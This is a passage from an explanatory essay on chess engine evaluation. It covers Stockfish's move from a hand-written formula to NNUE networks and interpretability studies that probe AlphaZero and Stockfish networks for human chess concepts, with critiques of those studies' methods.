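Most accepted changes are tiny by this measure. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) records one test in which the new version won 16,956 games, lost 16,591 and drew 29,877. That is a score of 50.3%, or a gain of 2.0 Elo. The two hypotheses in this test were that the change gains nothing and that it gains 2 points. Testing continues until the results favour one hypothesis by about 19 to 1. Developers can also test whether a change makes the program weaker, which lets them remove code that doesn't seem to help.

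In the TalkChess thread *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit*, someone asks what the limits 15,258 and 3,915 represent. Antoine Houdayer answers that there is no deeper reason for them: "We simply test patches, that are accepted if they bring Elo." Changing the limits would affect nearly every part of the evaluation, which would probably make a well-tuned program worse. It was easier to write changes that worked with the existing limits. The two limits may have stayed the same mainly because developers had tuned so many other numbers to work with them.

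A true statement about chess could fail this kind of test. A new term adds nothing if the search already finds what it describes, and a term that is slow to compute makes the program examine fewer positions, so it may play worse. A false statement could pass by compensating for an error in another term. Winning games is a reasonable standard for a chess program, and badly wrong terms would probably have made it lose games, but winning doesn't show that each term is true, because the developers tested each one together with a particular search and hundreds of other numbers.

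Some parts of the score weren't meant to describe the position. Version 12 includes a setting called contempt, which makes the program more or less willing to accept a draw. The developers set it to zero when printing the table of terms, so the table can differ from the score the program used in play.

Even the scale of the scores depends on the engine. Stockfish's guide to its scores converts them into chances of winning and drawing, using games the engine played against itself with about a minute per side. According to the guide, this conversion should shift as engines improve, with a score of 0.0 getting closer to a certain draw.

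### A network replaces the formula

By 2020 the formula had a stronger alternative, NNUE, which Yu Nasu had proposed for shogi. The Chess Programming Wiki credits Hisayori Noda with bringing it to Stockfish in 2019. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first official version to include it. NNUE added about 80 Elo, enough for Stockfish to score 61% against the same program without it.

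cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* describes how the first version worked. Each input stands for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy rook is on f7", and is 1 if the combination is on the board and 0 otherwise. There are 64 king squares and 641 slots for the other pieces (ten types on 64 squares, plus one slot that the network never uses), so each side has 64 × 641 = 41,024 inputs. The first layer turns these into 256 numbers per side. Two layers of 32 numbers follow, and then a single score. An ordinary move changes only two or three inputs, or all of one side's if the king moves, so the program can usually update the first layer instead of recomputing it. Even so, the network halved Stockfish's speed, from about 100 million positions per second to 50 million. It judged positions well enough to more than make up for that.

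The shogi commentary had nearly predicted this in 2015. It suggested that chess programs would play better if they assigned values to combinations of a king and one or two other pieces, but that running slower might cancel the gain.

None of these inputs records that a pawn is passed, a king is exposed or a rook attacks a queen. But the first network was trained on positions scored by classical Stockfish, so any match between the network and the old evaluation terms may come from those scores.

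Stockfish 12 kept the hand-written formula for lopsided positions, roughly those where one side was more than two and a half pawns ahead in material. It used the network for all other positions, and also when the formula's score came out close to level. Its "final evaluation" can therefore come from either one, but the line marked "classical evaluation" always gives the formula's score.

Stockfish's hand-written evaluation formula was removed from the development version on 11 July 2023 (Soszynski, 2023, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*). The wiki dates the removal to Stockfish 16, but that version had already come out on 30 June. The first official release without the formula was 16.1, in February 2024, as Stockfish's announcement confirms. The 2025 code still has one small hand-written score, a count of material, which is roughly the first line of Shannon's formula.

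Some developers objected. In Soszynski's thread, Andrea, who works on the related program ShashChess, calls the removal "a very bad idea". Andrea accepts that the network is stronger but says that the formula was already better than any human, and that its dozen or so factors match the ones in strategy books. A programmer could turn these factors on and off to imitate a player of a certain level, whereas Stockfish weakened its own play by making random errors. Students could also compare the formula with the network to see where the network's judgement went beyond what a human could follow. Before the removal, they could look up each term and its parts for any position in the Stockfish Evaluation Guide, a browser tool that the Chess Programming Wiki describes.

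Another participant compared two copies of the program with the same search, one with the mixed evaluation and one with only the network. In one position, the mixed version took 38 seconds to choose a knight capture for White and scored the position as 2.85 pawns in Black's favor. The network-only version found a different move in three seconds and scored the position as equal. This is only one position, but it illustrates why developers who measured everything by playing strength saw little reason to keep the formula.

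Andrea's complaint is fair as far as teaching goes, but the claim that the factors can be mapped "exactly" to human thinking is too strong. Strategy books cover king safety, but none of them gives a queen near the king a value of 10 and a knight 81. The formula was readable in that people could see which quantities went into it and follow the arithmetic, but the reason a number had its particular value was often as obscure as the reason for a weight in the network.

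### Attacks and pawn pairs return as inputs

The change that gained 2.0 Elo in testing brought back part of what the old formula covered. Its "Threat Inputs" give the network information about which pieces attack which. Each input stands for a pair of pieces on particular squares, such as a white knight on e5 and a black rook on f7, and is active when the first piece attacks the square of the second. The earlier king-and-piece inputs remain alongside them. With more time per move, the same change gained more, about 3.8 Elo in one test and 7.0 in another. It went into Stockfish 18, released in 2026. The Stockfish project puts that version at up to 46 Elo above version 17, counting all improvements.

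The old threats term gave 89 units in the middlegame and 119 in the endgame for each enemy rook that a knight or bishop attacked, however well protected the rook was. With Threat Inputs, the engineers have gone back to encoding attacks, but training determines how much each attack matters. A Threat Input indicates only that an attack exists, which anyone can check on the board. Its weight can be different for every pair of squares, and later layers can change its effect depending on the rest of the position.

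Threat Inputs make a large difference to what a probe can show. Suppose a white queen on d1 attacks a black rook on d8. A network given only the positions of the pieces has to combine the queen, the rook and the six empty squares between them to detect the attack. With Threat Inputs, ordinary chess code has done this before the network runs. Now suppose the reference concept is the number of black pieces that White's knights attack. If the inputs cover every pair of a white knight and a black piece it attacks, the concept is a sum of inputs, and a linear probe on the raw input already scores r² = 1. A high score at a later layer would show only that the network had kept the information.

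The input baseline therefore has to use the inputs the network receives. A researcher who computed it from a plain list of pieces and squares, as would be right for AlphaZero, would credit the network with work that the engineers' code had done. The full threats term is a harder test because some of its other bonuses depend on how well the attacked piece is protected. A weighted sum of pairs can't fully capture these combinations of attackers and defenders, so a network could still show a real gain over the correct baseline.

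Stockfish 19, also from 2026, removed redundant threat inputs and added "pawn-pair features", and its developers report a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18. If these features record which two pawns stand on which squares, as the name suggests, then the network again receives doubled pawns directly as an input, 76 years after Shannon gave them a value of half a pawn. The baseline for probing also changes between versions 18 and 19, so the same probe score could mean different things in the two networks.

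## AlphaZero measured against Stockfish 8

Unlike Stockfish's latest networks, AlphaZero was not given attacks or pawn pairs as inputs. It also learned without Stockfish's formula, so any concepts it shares with Stockfish were learned independently. McGrath and colleagues published their search for such concepts as a preprint in 2021 and in revised form in *PNAS* in 2022. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007.

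### The network and the probes

AlphaZero's network suggests moves and predicts the game's result, and a search uses both to explore continuations before the program moves. Training brings the suggestions closer to the moves the search chose, and the predictions closer to how the games ended. McGrath and colleagues trained a network this way for a million steps, with 4,096 positions in each. After every 1,000 steps, they began using the updated network to play new games. They probed the network alone, without the search.

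Each of the 20 layers in the network's main body is a block, which adds what it computes to the activations it received:

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ + f(zₙ)

Here zₙ denotes the activations after block n, and f denotes the next block's own calculation. If one block computes that a queen is under attack, later blocks receive that result automatically unless a block in between cancels it or adds numbers that obscure it.

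Some Stockfish terms come in nine versions, according to the list of concepts that Sandmann and colleagues took from the study. These terms are given for the side to move, for the opponent and for both combined, and each of these has a middlegame value, an endgame value and a blend of the two.

The researchers randomly drew 100,000 positions for fitting, 30,000 for choosing the penalty on large weights, and 30,000 for the test from 100,000 human games. Each game supplied one position for fitting on average, and because the researchers sampled positions rather than whole games, more than half of the test positions probably come from games also used for fitting. Positions from the same game often share most of their pawns, so the test may have been slightly easier than the phrase "unseen data" suggests. A linear probe can't exploit this overlap much, but setting aside whole games for the test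 would have prevented it.

### What the network learned, when and where

For each concept, the researchers plotted the probe's score as a surface over the number of training steps and the depth in the network. They call this a what–when–where plot. Two edges of the surface show baselines, one for the raw input and the other for the untrained network. Random labels, used as a further control, scored zero everywhere.

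Many of the surfaces have the same shape. The score is low in every block until about step 32,000, roughly 3% of the way through training. At later steps, it starts low in the first block, rises steeply over the first ten blocks and then levels off. The table gives results for some of the most important concepts, several of which depart from this pattern.

| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
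| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 from block 10 onwards |
| Threats | Low scores. The match improves during training, then weakens as AlphaZero gets stronger |
| Material | After about 100,000 steps, harder to predict from the later blocks |
| Imbalance | Predictable from early blocks but not from the last one |
| Many pawn concepts | Low scores |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Accuracy rises through the whole network |

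Most scores stop rising around block 10, so the last ten blocks must mostly be doing something the list doesn't cover. McGrath and colleagues suggest that these blocks select moves or compute features that nobody had labelled. A mate threat becomes detectable only in later blocks, presumably because it depends on what the opponent could do next.

They also conclude that, with these baselines, a rise in the score can only come from a change in the network's representations. That is true, but the change could be one of size. Their probe pays a penalty λ for every unit of weight. Suppose an activation has variance v, is uncorrelated with the others and would get a positive weight a without the penalty. With the penalty, its weight shrinks to

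a − λ/(2v)

or to zero if this is negative. If training merely doubled every activation, v would become 4v and a would become a/2. The penalty would then remove half as large a share of the weight as before, so the score would rise although the activations contained nothing new. Choosing the best penalty for each probe would correct for this, and the researchers did choose λ by cross-validation. But according to Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, who repeated part of the study, they chose between only two values, 0.01 and 0.001. Growing activations can hardly explain the whole pattern, though, because they would have raised all the scores, and some of the scores fell.

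### How much of the total score is material

An r² above 0.75 for the total score is weak evidence that AlphaZero rediscovered most of what Stockfish's programmers knew, because material dominates the total. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, which analyses Stockfish 14.1, attributes 57% of the variance of the hand-written score to material, 9% to king safety and 1% to threats. These shares are Shapley values, meaning the amount each term adds to r², averaged over all possible orders of adding the terms.

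Material on its own would have a higher r² than 57% if it correlates with the other terms, and it probably does, since a side with an extra rook usually has more mobility as well. Call the sum of the other terms R. If material has a standard deviation of 1, R has a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between them is ρ, then material alone predicts the total with

r² = (1 + ρs)² / (1 + s² + 2ρs)

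If we hold material's Shapley share at 57% and treat R as a single term for simplicity, material alone scores 0.57 when ρ is 0, 0.72 when ρ is 0.3 and 0.82 when ρ is 0.5. Material could therefore account for most or perhaps all of AlphaZero's 0.75. This is only a rough estimate, because the 57% comes from a later Stockfish and a different set of positions. The material term is also more than a plain piece count. An easy, direct check would be to predict Stockfish 8's total from material alone on the same test positions, then measure how much AlphaZero's activations add.

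The raw-input baseline doesn't settle this. Counting pieces takes only a weighted sum of the inputs, but a sparse probe does it badly because it has to combine hundreds of inputs, most of which are zero in most positions. If material is measured in pawns, each pawn should have a weight of 1. With λ = 0.01, the formula above shrinks that weight to 0.98 for a square that holds a pawn in 30% of positions, to about 0.5 for a square that holds one in 1%, and to zero for a square that holds one in 0.5%.

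McGrath and colleagues report that their probe could not predict even a simple difference in material before AlphaZero was trained, and they attribute this to the probe's sparsity. A low pre-training baseline for Stockfish's total score is therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero computed anything harder than a piece count.

The result may also depend on the details of the test. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained networks for smaller boards. On a 6×6 board, a probe could detect which side had more pieces even before the network was trained. They think this is because the network was fairly large and had skip connections, like AlphaZero's. Their network for a 4×5 board had no skip connections, and the probe could detect the concept there only after training.

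### Twelve positions with a queen to capture

The probe's largest errors are good evidence that it captured more than a piece count. McGrath and colleagues took the total-score probe at block 10 of the fully trained network, where it was most accurate, and examined the 15 of 30,000 test positions with squared residuals beyond the 99.95th percentile. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was better for White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The researchers say this was the first combination of concept, block and training stage they tried, so they didn't search for a favorable example.

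Suppose again that the queens are being exchanged, this time with White about to recapture. If Stockfish's formula gives −9 and the probe predicts 0, the residual is −9. A probe that read a plain count of the pieces on the board would also have predicted about −9, so the residual would have been near 0 and the position would not have stood out.

The researchers fitted the probe to Stockfish's score, so a plain count would have improved its fit. The probe did not use one, which suggests that by block 10 the count is no longer easy to read separately from the expected recapture. This is consistent with the finding that Stockfish's material score becomes harder to predict from the later blocks of a well-trained network. Those blocks may represent the material that will be left after the exchange.

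In these positions the formula is wrong about who is winning, but inside Stockfish the search would have played the recapture before applying the formula. Researchers who use the formula alone as ground truth lose that correction, so the residuals show where the labels fail to account for the recapture.

AlphaZero may not have judged all 12 positions correctly, because the probe's prediction is not the network's own forecast and a recapture can also be a mistake. To check, one could compare AlphaZero's forecast with Stockfish's score after a long search. One could also let Stockfish finish all pending captures, label each position with the resulting score and refit the probe. A clear rise in r² would mean that the original labels caused part of the shortfall.

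The 12 positions themselves explain very little of that shortfall. If Stockfish's total has a standard deviation of three pawns, 12 errors of nine pawns each reduce r² by

12 × 9² / (30,000 × 3²) = 0.0036

The missing quarter must come mostly from the other positions. Pending captures of rooks, knights and pawns could cause many smaller errors of the same kind, but we can't tell how many by analyzing only the extreme cases.

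The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network learned to look ahead because of its search. The search runs to a fixed depth and sometimes stops halfway through an exchange, so the network has to evaluate the unfinished exchange correctly. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson argue against a related explanation, that the network looks ahead because it learned to suggest moves and predict results at the same time. Stockfish's network only evaluates positions, yet it also detects forks and pawns that are about to promote. Learning to predict results may be enough to teach a network this, since its predictions improve when it accounts for a queen that is about to be captured.

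### What a low score could mean

The low score for threats is harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues think AlphaZero may compute threats but value them differently from Stockfish. But as with the invented king-safety formula K, a different valuation doesn't lower a linear probe's score if the network keeps the components separate.

Suppose the old program recognises four kinds of threat, independent and with equal variance, and adds them up as

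T = 4t₁ + 3t₂ + 2t₃ + t₄

If linear probes predict every component well, adding up their predictions with Stockfish's weights gives a good linear prediction of the total. So if a probe predicts the total badly, either an important component isn't linearly available at that layer, or the penalty stopped the probe from using it.

The network might instead keep only its own total, t₁ + 2t₂ + 3t₃ + 4t₄. The correlation between the two totals is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4)/30, or 2/3, which gives an r² of 0.44. This score is moderate even though the network reverses the programmers' order of importance. For the score to be very low, the network would have to give some kinds of threat almost no weight, or a weight with the opposite sign.

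It seems more likely that AlphaZero and Stockfish count different things as threats. Stockfish gives a bonus for an attack on a rook even if the rook can move away. If AlphaZero's activations register only attacks that win something, the probe can't recover the harmless ones, whatever its weights. This would also explain why the probe's match to Stockfish improved and then weakened during training. The network would first learn to represent attacks in general, as Stockfish does, and later discard those that lead nowhere. Researchers could test this guess by checking whether the probe's errors are largest in positions with many harmless attacks.

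The blended versions of the terms are a further difficulty because blending multiplies a term by a weight that depends on how many pieces are left, and a weighted sum of activations can't multiply two activations together. The researchers also had separate middlegame and endgame versions, so comparing the scores of all three versions would show how much the blending matters.

These explanations don't account for low scores on plain facts, which involve no valuation. On the 4×5 board, Hammersborg and Strümke found that their network represented being in check only weakly throughout training. Yet it drew almost all its games, which is the correct result with best play on that board. Evidently the network either played well without a clear signal for check or encoded check in a form that the probe couldn't use. Some of AlphaZero's low pawn scores may have a similar explanation. A sparse probe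 will also score poorly on any pawn concept that the network spreads across many squares.

### Predicting AlphaZero's forecast from the concepts

Because a probe can't show whether a concept matters to the network's judgement, McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's forecast from the concepts. The forecast runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so they used the model

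v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where the c's are the concepts, the w's and b are fitted, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

In one version, the concepts were the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and the data included only positions in which at least one of these differences was not zero. If the weight for a pawn is 0.3 and b is 0, an extra pawn gives a forecast of 0.29, an extra knight worth three pawns gives 0.72, and an extra queen worth nine gives 0.99. A piece's value is its weight divided by the pawn's weight. After about 128,000 training steps, AlphaZero's piece values were close to the ones that beginners learn, although it had not been given those values.

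They fitted these weights by minimising absolute errors because, according to *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, minimising squared errors systematically underestimated the piece weights. If they judged "underestimated" by comparison with the textbook values, then those values influenced the choice of a method that ended up confirming them. The effect is probably minor, since Pálsson and Björnsson tried both methods on Stockfish and squared errors gave only slightly lower values.

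In another version, McGrath and colleagues used six of Stockfish's terms, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. At the start of training, no weight differed reliably from zero. The weights for material and space did by step 2,000, but those for king safety, threats and mobility did only after step 8,000. These last three weights grew substantially from step 32,000, when the probes' scores also jumped. Imbalance briefly had a tiny weight, which then fell back to about zero. A probe can't recover imbalance from the last block either, so AlphaZero's forecast seems to make little direct use of it.

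Material came early, which isn't surprising. Hammersborg and Strümke saw this too on the 4×5 board and explain that, when players move almost at random, the side with more pieces controls more squares and is more likely to deliver checkmate by chance. The early weight on space could have a similar cause.

The weight on threats is compatible with the low probe score because the two tests measure different things. AlphaZero's forecast can respond to real dangers that overlap with Stockfish's list of threats, even if no probe could reconstruct that list from AlphaZero's activations. The six terms leave out passed pawns, the placement of individual pieces and other factors, so a weight may partly reflect an omitted term. For example, a high weight for mobility might be partly due to well-placed rooks.

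### Kramnik's games and a public copy

Stockfish supplied the labels for most of these measurements, but some of the evidence comes from elsewhere. Before seeing the other results, Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 of its games against the version from step 16,000. Kramnik thought that the earlier version evaluated pieces crudely and lost material in exchanges, while the later one evaluated material well.

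The version from step 64,000 beat the one from step 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws, and Kramnik thought the main difference was its understanding of king safety. He cited king safety again when comparing steps 64,000 and 128,000. (The published results for that pairing, 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, add up to 80 games, not 100.) A strong player explaining lost games would probably mention material and king safety anyway, but Kramnik put them in the same order as the regression did.

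AlphaZero's openings changed in the same period. After White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, Black has 20 legal replies. For the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero gave them roughly equal probabilities, so four popular replies together had about 20% of the probability. By step 60,000, those four had 80%. The researchers suspect that the network needed the basic concepts before it could recognise a good opening.

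The same training procedure can produce networks with quite different preferences. In one well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Of four networks from separate training runs, two gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply more than 85%. Even if all four encode king safety in the same way, that evidently doesn't determine which move they prefer.

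Other researchers can't repeat the study on AlphaZero because DeepMind has not released the network. Hammersborg and Strümke instead used versions of Leela Chess Zero with nearly the same architecture. They probed 12 stages of training for eight yes-or-no concepts, with random labels as a control, and found a "striking similarity" to the original plots. The network first learned to represent being in check, and soon afterwards attacks on either queen. Pawn concepts were stronger in the earlier layers. None of the eight concepts was a Stockfish score, so the replication supports the general method and the yes-or-no results, but not the figure of 0.75 for the total score.

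### Why Stockfish 8

*Game Changer* (2019), Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan's analysis of AlphaZero's play, led McGrath and colleagues to this "in itself arbitrary" choice. Such a choice exists only in fields that have programs like Stockfish. An early comment on the Alignment Forum, *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, is positive about the study but raises the concern that the approach will be hard to extend to fuzzier subjects, where nobody can code the concepts reliably.

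Switching to another version of Stockfish could change the scores more than one might expect. Suppose the new version's total score has a correlation of 0.95 with Stockfish 8's. A probe with an r² of 0.75 makes predictions that correlate about 0.87 with Stockfish 8's total. The correlation between the same predictions and the new version's total must lie within

0.87 × 0.95 ± √((1 − 0.75)(1 − 0.95²))

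which is between 0.67 and 0.98. The r² could therefore be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.96. Refitting the probe to the new labels should bring it up from the bottom of this range, but by an amount that depends on what the network contains. The timing of the rises is probably more reliable than their height, because every stage of training faced the same version of Stockfish.

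## Stockfish's neural network measured against its own hand-written evaluation

AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 differ in their search, their training and the scale of their scores. Stockfish 14.1, from 2021, allows a cleaner comparison because it contains both a hand-written formula and a neural network, and the same search can use either one. For *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson drew 100,000 positions at random from a collection generated by Leela Chess Zero and scored each one with both evaluators, without any search.

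The formula's score is the sum of thirteen terms. Twelve of them, including material, mobility and king safety, also appear in Stockfish 8. The other, "winnable", shrinks the score in endings that are hard to win, such as a queen against a rook.

### A linear stand-in for the network

The first method replaces the network with something readable. Pálsson and Björnsson looked for the weights that bring

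w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₃c₁₃ + b

as close as possible to the network's score, where the c's are the formula's terms. This is a linear surrogate. If they had fitted it to the formula's own score, every weight would have been 1. The network's weights differed most from the formula's for winnable, space and king safety, and all three were lower.

They fitted similar models to simpler features. When the models used only the differences in piece counts, the piece values for both evaluators were close to the textbook ones, slightly higher for the formula and slightly lower for the network. Among the yes-or-no features, the network gave higher scores for having both bishops, connected rooks, control of an open file, and an opponent with doubled pawns.

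A weight doesn't show how much a term matters overall. A term can have a large weight and still hardly affect the scores if it is zero in most positions.

### Shapley values

We could measure a term's overall importance by how much r² rises when we add it to the model, but the rise depends on which terms are already there. Suppose material alone predicts an evaluator's score with an r² of 0.60, mobility alone with 0.30, and both together with 0.70. Mobility then adds 0.30 if it is the first term in the model, but only 0.10 if material is already there.

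| Order | Material adds | Mobility adds |
|---|---|---|
| Material first | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Mobility first | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A term's Shapley value is its average addition over all orders. In each row the two additions sum to 0.70, so the two Shapley values do too. Thirteen terms can be added in over six billion orders, and Pálsson and Björnsson estimated the averages from a sample of them.

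The first two columns of numbers below show their results for Stockfish 14.1. The last column shows each of the network's values divided by the network's total.

| Term | Formula | Network | Network, as a share of its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 0.55 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.25 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 0.03 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.05 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
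| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.03 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.00 |
| Pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.749 | 1.00 |

The network's total conflicts with another figure in the paper. Shapley values must add up to the r² of the model with all the terms, so the thirteen terms should explain about 75% of the variance in the network's scores. But Pálsson and Björnsson write that the terms explain less than 50%, and they give no reason for the difference. The formula's column adds up to 1, as it should, which suggests that the Shapley calculation works, but the two figures can't both describe the same model on the same positions. The two evaluators differ more if the lower figure is right. An r² of 0.75 means a correlation of 0.87 between the surrogate and the network, while an r² below 0.5 means a correlation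 below 0.71.

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material than the formula does, but the last column makes this doubtful. Material's value falls from 0.573 to 0.412 mostly because the thirteen terms together explain less of the network's score than of the formula's. Material accounts for 55% of the part they do explain, almost the same share as in the formula. King safety declines by both measures, with its value falling to less than a quarter of its value in the formula and its share to less than a third.

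The winnable term has a lower weight in the network but a higher Shapley value, possibly because its sign shows which side is ahead. To shrink a score of +3 to +1, for example, the term has to equal −2, which is opposite in sign to the score. Some of the term's importance may come from this information rather than from any judgement about difficult endings.

Shapley values can also give credit to a term that an evaluator ignores. Suppose an evaluator uses only material, and king safety has a correlation of 0.5 with material. King safety alone then predicts the score with an r² of 0.25 but adds nothing once material is in the model, so its Shapley value is 0.125. King safety's Shapley value of 0.019 for Stockfish's network could therefore come entirely from its correlation with other terms.

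Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, warns against another misreading, which is to treat a Shapley value as the change that removing something would cause. In the example with material and mobility, mobility has a Shapley value of 0.20, but removing it from the full model lowers r² by only 0.10.

### Probes on the input and the first layer

The surrogate and the Shapley values use only the network's final score. To look inside the network, Pálsson and Björnsson trained ridge probes for each term, choosing the penalty from ten values between 0.01 and 1,000. They probed the network's input and the output of its first hidden layer. They didn't probe the later layers because those are very small and the network has eight versions of them, one for each range of piece counts.

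Every term was easier to predict from the first layer than from the input. The score for the winnable term more than quadrupled, while the score for the space term barely rose. Material was easy to predict at every stage of the game. The probes for king safety and threats generally predicted poorly, though they did somewhat better early in the game and in endings with five to eight pieces, including kings and pawns.

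Pálsson and Björnsson take the rise from input to first layer as evidence that the network learned to represent these terms, but the input probe has few examples of each input, which weakens this evidence. Each of the more than 20,000 inputs describes a piece on a square together with the position of a king. If an average position has 20 pieces besides the kings, each input is active on average in only about 100 of the 100,000 positions, and in far fewer if it involves a king on an unusual square. A probe can't estimate a weight well from so few examples. The first layer condenses these inputs into about 2,000 numbers, using weights that the network learned from billions of positions. This alone could raise a probe's score, even for a term that is just a weighted sum of the inputs. Training the input probe on more positions would show how much of the rise comes from the shortage of examples,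 and probing an untrained copy of the network would show how much comes from condensing the inputs at all.

### Why the network does not lack king safety

All three methods give a low figure for king safety, which might suggest that the network had neglected the king.

Pálsson and Björnsson then examined by hand the positions in which the formula and the network gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. The network was generally better at detecting dangers that take several moves to appear, such as forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. The formula often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluation better reflected whether the attack would succeed.

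The danger points in Stockfish 12's formula show how such an exaggeration can arise. Suppose a king has 500 points, which give a middlegame penalty of 61 units. A safe check by the enemy queen adds 772 points and raises the penalty to 395 units. The increase is worth more than a pawn and a half, whether the check leads to mate or the king can step aside. When Stockfish played with this formula, its search could examine the moves after the check to determine which was the case.

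A network that recognises harmless checks will therefore get a low score from a probe trained on the formula's king-safety term. In a simplified case, let the old score be

K = R + H

where R is the danger from attacks that work and H is the danger the formula assigns to harmless ones. Suppose R and H are independent, with variances of 1 and 3. A network that represents R perfectly and ignores H gives an r² of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. A network that represents H perfectly and misses every real attack gives 0.75. The probe ranks the worse evaluator higher.

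The network may also have no single number for king safety. Each input combines a piece with the position of a king, so the network can learn a separate value for each combination. Later layers can adjust the result for the rest of the position. The probes covered only the first layer, so they would have missed an estimate of king safety that the network finishes computing in later layers.

The inspection by hand is limited because it covered only positions where the evaluators strongly disagreed, and because Pálsson and Björnsson describe recurring patterns without counting how often each evaluator was right. But the network also plays much better than the formula when both use the same search, which would be hard to explain if the network did not account for attacks on the king.

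### What a better reference for king safety would need

Pálsson and Björnsson call for future work on more intricate concepts, such as king safety. The most important change would be to label positions by whether an attack on the king works. A program could search each position and record whether the attacker can force mate within, say, eight moves. This label would be a fact about the position, but it would miss slower attacks, so a second label could record whether the attack wins material in a long search.

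The search that produces this second label should not use the network being tested. Otherwise the labels would partly come from the network's own evaluations, and some of its agreement with them would be automatic. Running the search with the old formula avoids this, but introduces some of the formula's errors into the labels.

Probing the parts of the old term separately would also help. Anyone can check on the board how many pieces attack the squares around the king, which pawns shelter it and which safe checks exist. If the probes predicted these parts well but the total badly, the cause would be either the way the formula combines them or the probe's inability to square a sum. If they predicted pawn shelter well but safe checks badly, that would support the idea that the network discards harmless checks.

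Spinnato's method removes pieces from the board in many combinations, up to 10,000 per position, and has Stockfish 17.1 search each altered board for a tenth of a second. The Shapley formula then gives each piece a share of the winning chances. In one position a white pawn counts in Black's favour, because without it White could give checkmate in several of the altered positions. The method needs no definitions of concepts such as king safety. However, the scores come from the network and the search together, so they don't isolate the network's contribution. Many of the altered positions also could never arise from the original one.

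### What the network learned from

Pálsson and Björnsson's results are also hard to interpret because Stockfish's network, unlike AlphaZero, has the old formula in its ancestry.

sf-x's *Stockfish NNUE*, a guide to an early version, describes the original training procedure. The user first ran Stockfish with its hand-written formula, searching each position to a fixed depth and saving the result. The network then learned to predict those results. In further rounds, the network replaced the formula in the search, and the user trained it again on the new scores. Henk Drost was already doing this in June 2020. Drost's *Stockfish NN release (NNUE)* shares a network trained on searches eight half-moves deep and mentions using it to generate new data. According to a reader's comment on cp4space, the networks in the official program had already gone through such repeated training. If so, even the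 first official network learned from the formula partly through earlier networks.

These networks learned from search results, not from the formula's immediate score for each position. In the example with the queen's check, the formula subtracts an extra 334 units, but a search that finds the king's escape returns a score without most of that penalty. A network trained on the search results would learn that the check is harmless. So the mismatch in king safety could have arisen even if the network had learned only from the old program.

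In 2021 the developers changed the training data several times. The notes that they attach to each change, which the site Next Chess Move reprints, record much of the history:

- In May, as Sobczyk (2021) explains in *Dev Builds » 20210518-1606*, a new design learned from 64 billion positions that the previous network had generated and scored.
- In June the developers switched to data from Leela Chess Zero's games against itself, according to JWmer (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724*. The Leela team welcomed this in *The importance of open data* (2021). A week later, MichaelB7 (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2116*, continued training from an earlier network on a mixture of two collections.
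- In July, MichaelB7 (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210724-1604*, describes another network that began from an existing one and learned from 16 billion newly generated positions. Only a fifth of its training target came from evaluations, and the rest came from who won the games.
- In August, Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005*, introduced the input format that Pálsson and Björnsson later probed. The new network trained on one collection and then on another.
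- In September, SFisGOD (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210906-1208*, adjusted several hundred numbers in the later layers by an automatic tuning method. The result had to pass tests in over 200,000 games, much as a change to the old formula would have done.

The announcement of Stockfish 14, in July, mentions billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. In Edsel Apostol's forum thread *NNUE training set generation*, Connor McMonigle says that Leela scored most of these positions. Version 14.1 came out in October with another network file, which Lauer (2021) lists in *games-board/stockfish*, a package for the Gentoo operating system.

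Pálsson and Björnsson took their positions from a Leela collection called "training_data", and one of MichaelB7's two collections is called "Training_Data". If these are the same file, some of their test positions may have been in the network's training data. The overlap would probably make little difference with so many positions, but a fresh sample would remove the doubt.

Leela's share of Stockfish's training data has kept growing. Stockfish 18 used over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations, and the developers of Stockfish 19 used a strong Leela network to rescore all of their training positions, hundreds of billions in total. Leela learns from its own games, as AlphaZero did, so these scores don't come from Stockfish's hand-written formula.

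### How much of the agreement is inherited

The network's clearest inheritance from the hand-written formula is its material values. The May 2021 design includes a direct path from the input to the final score, with a value for each piece on each square, and Sobczyk set those values to the formula's material values before training began. The August design probably kept this starting point. Training could change the values, but near-textbook piece values in such a network are weak evidence that it learned them through training. AlphaZero provides better evidence that a network can learn them, since it reached similar values from random starting weights.

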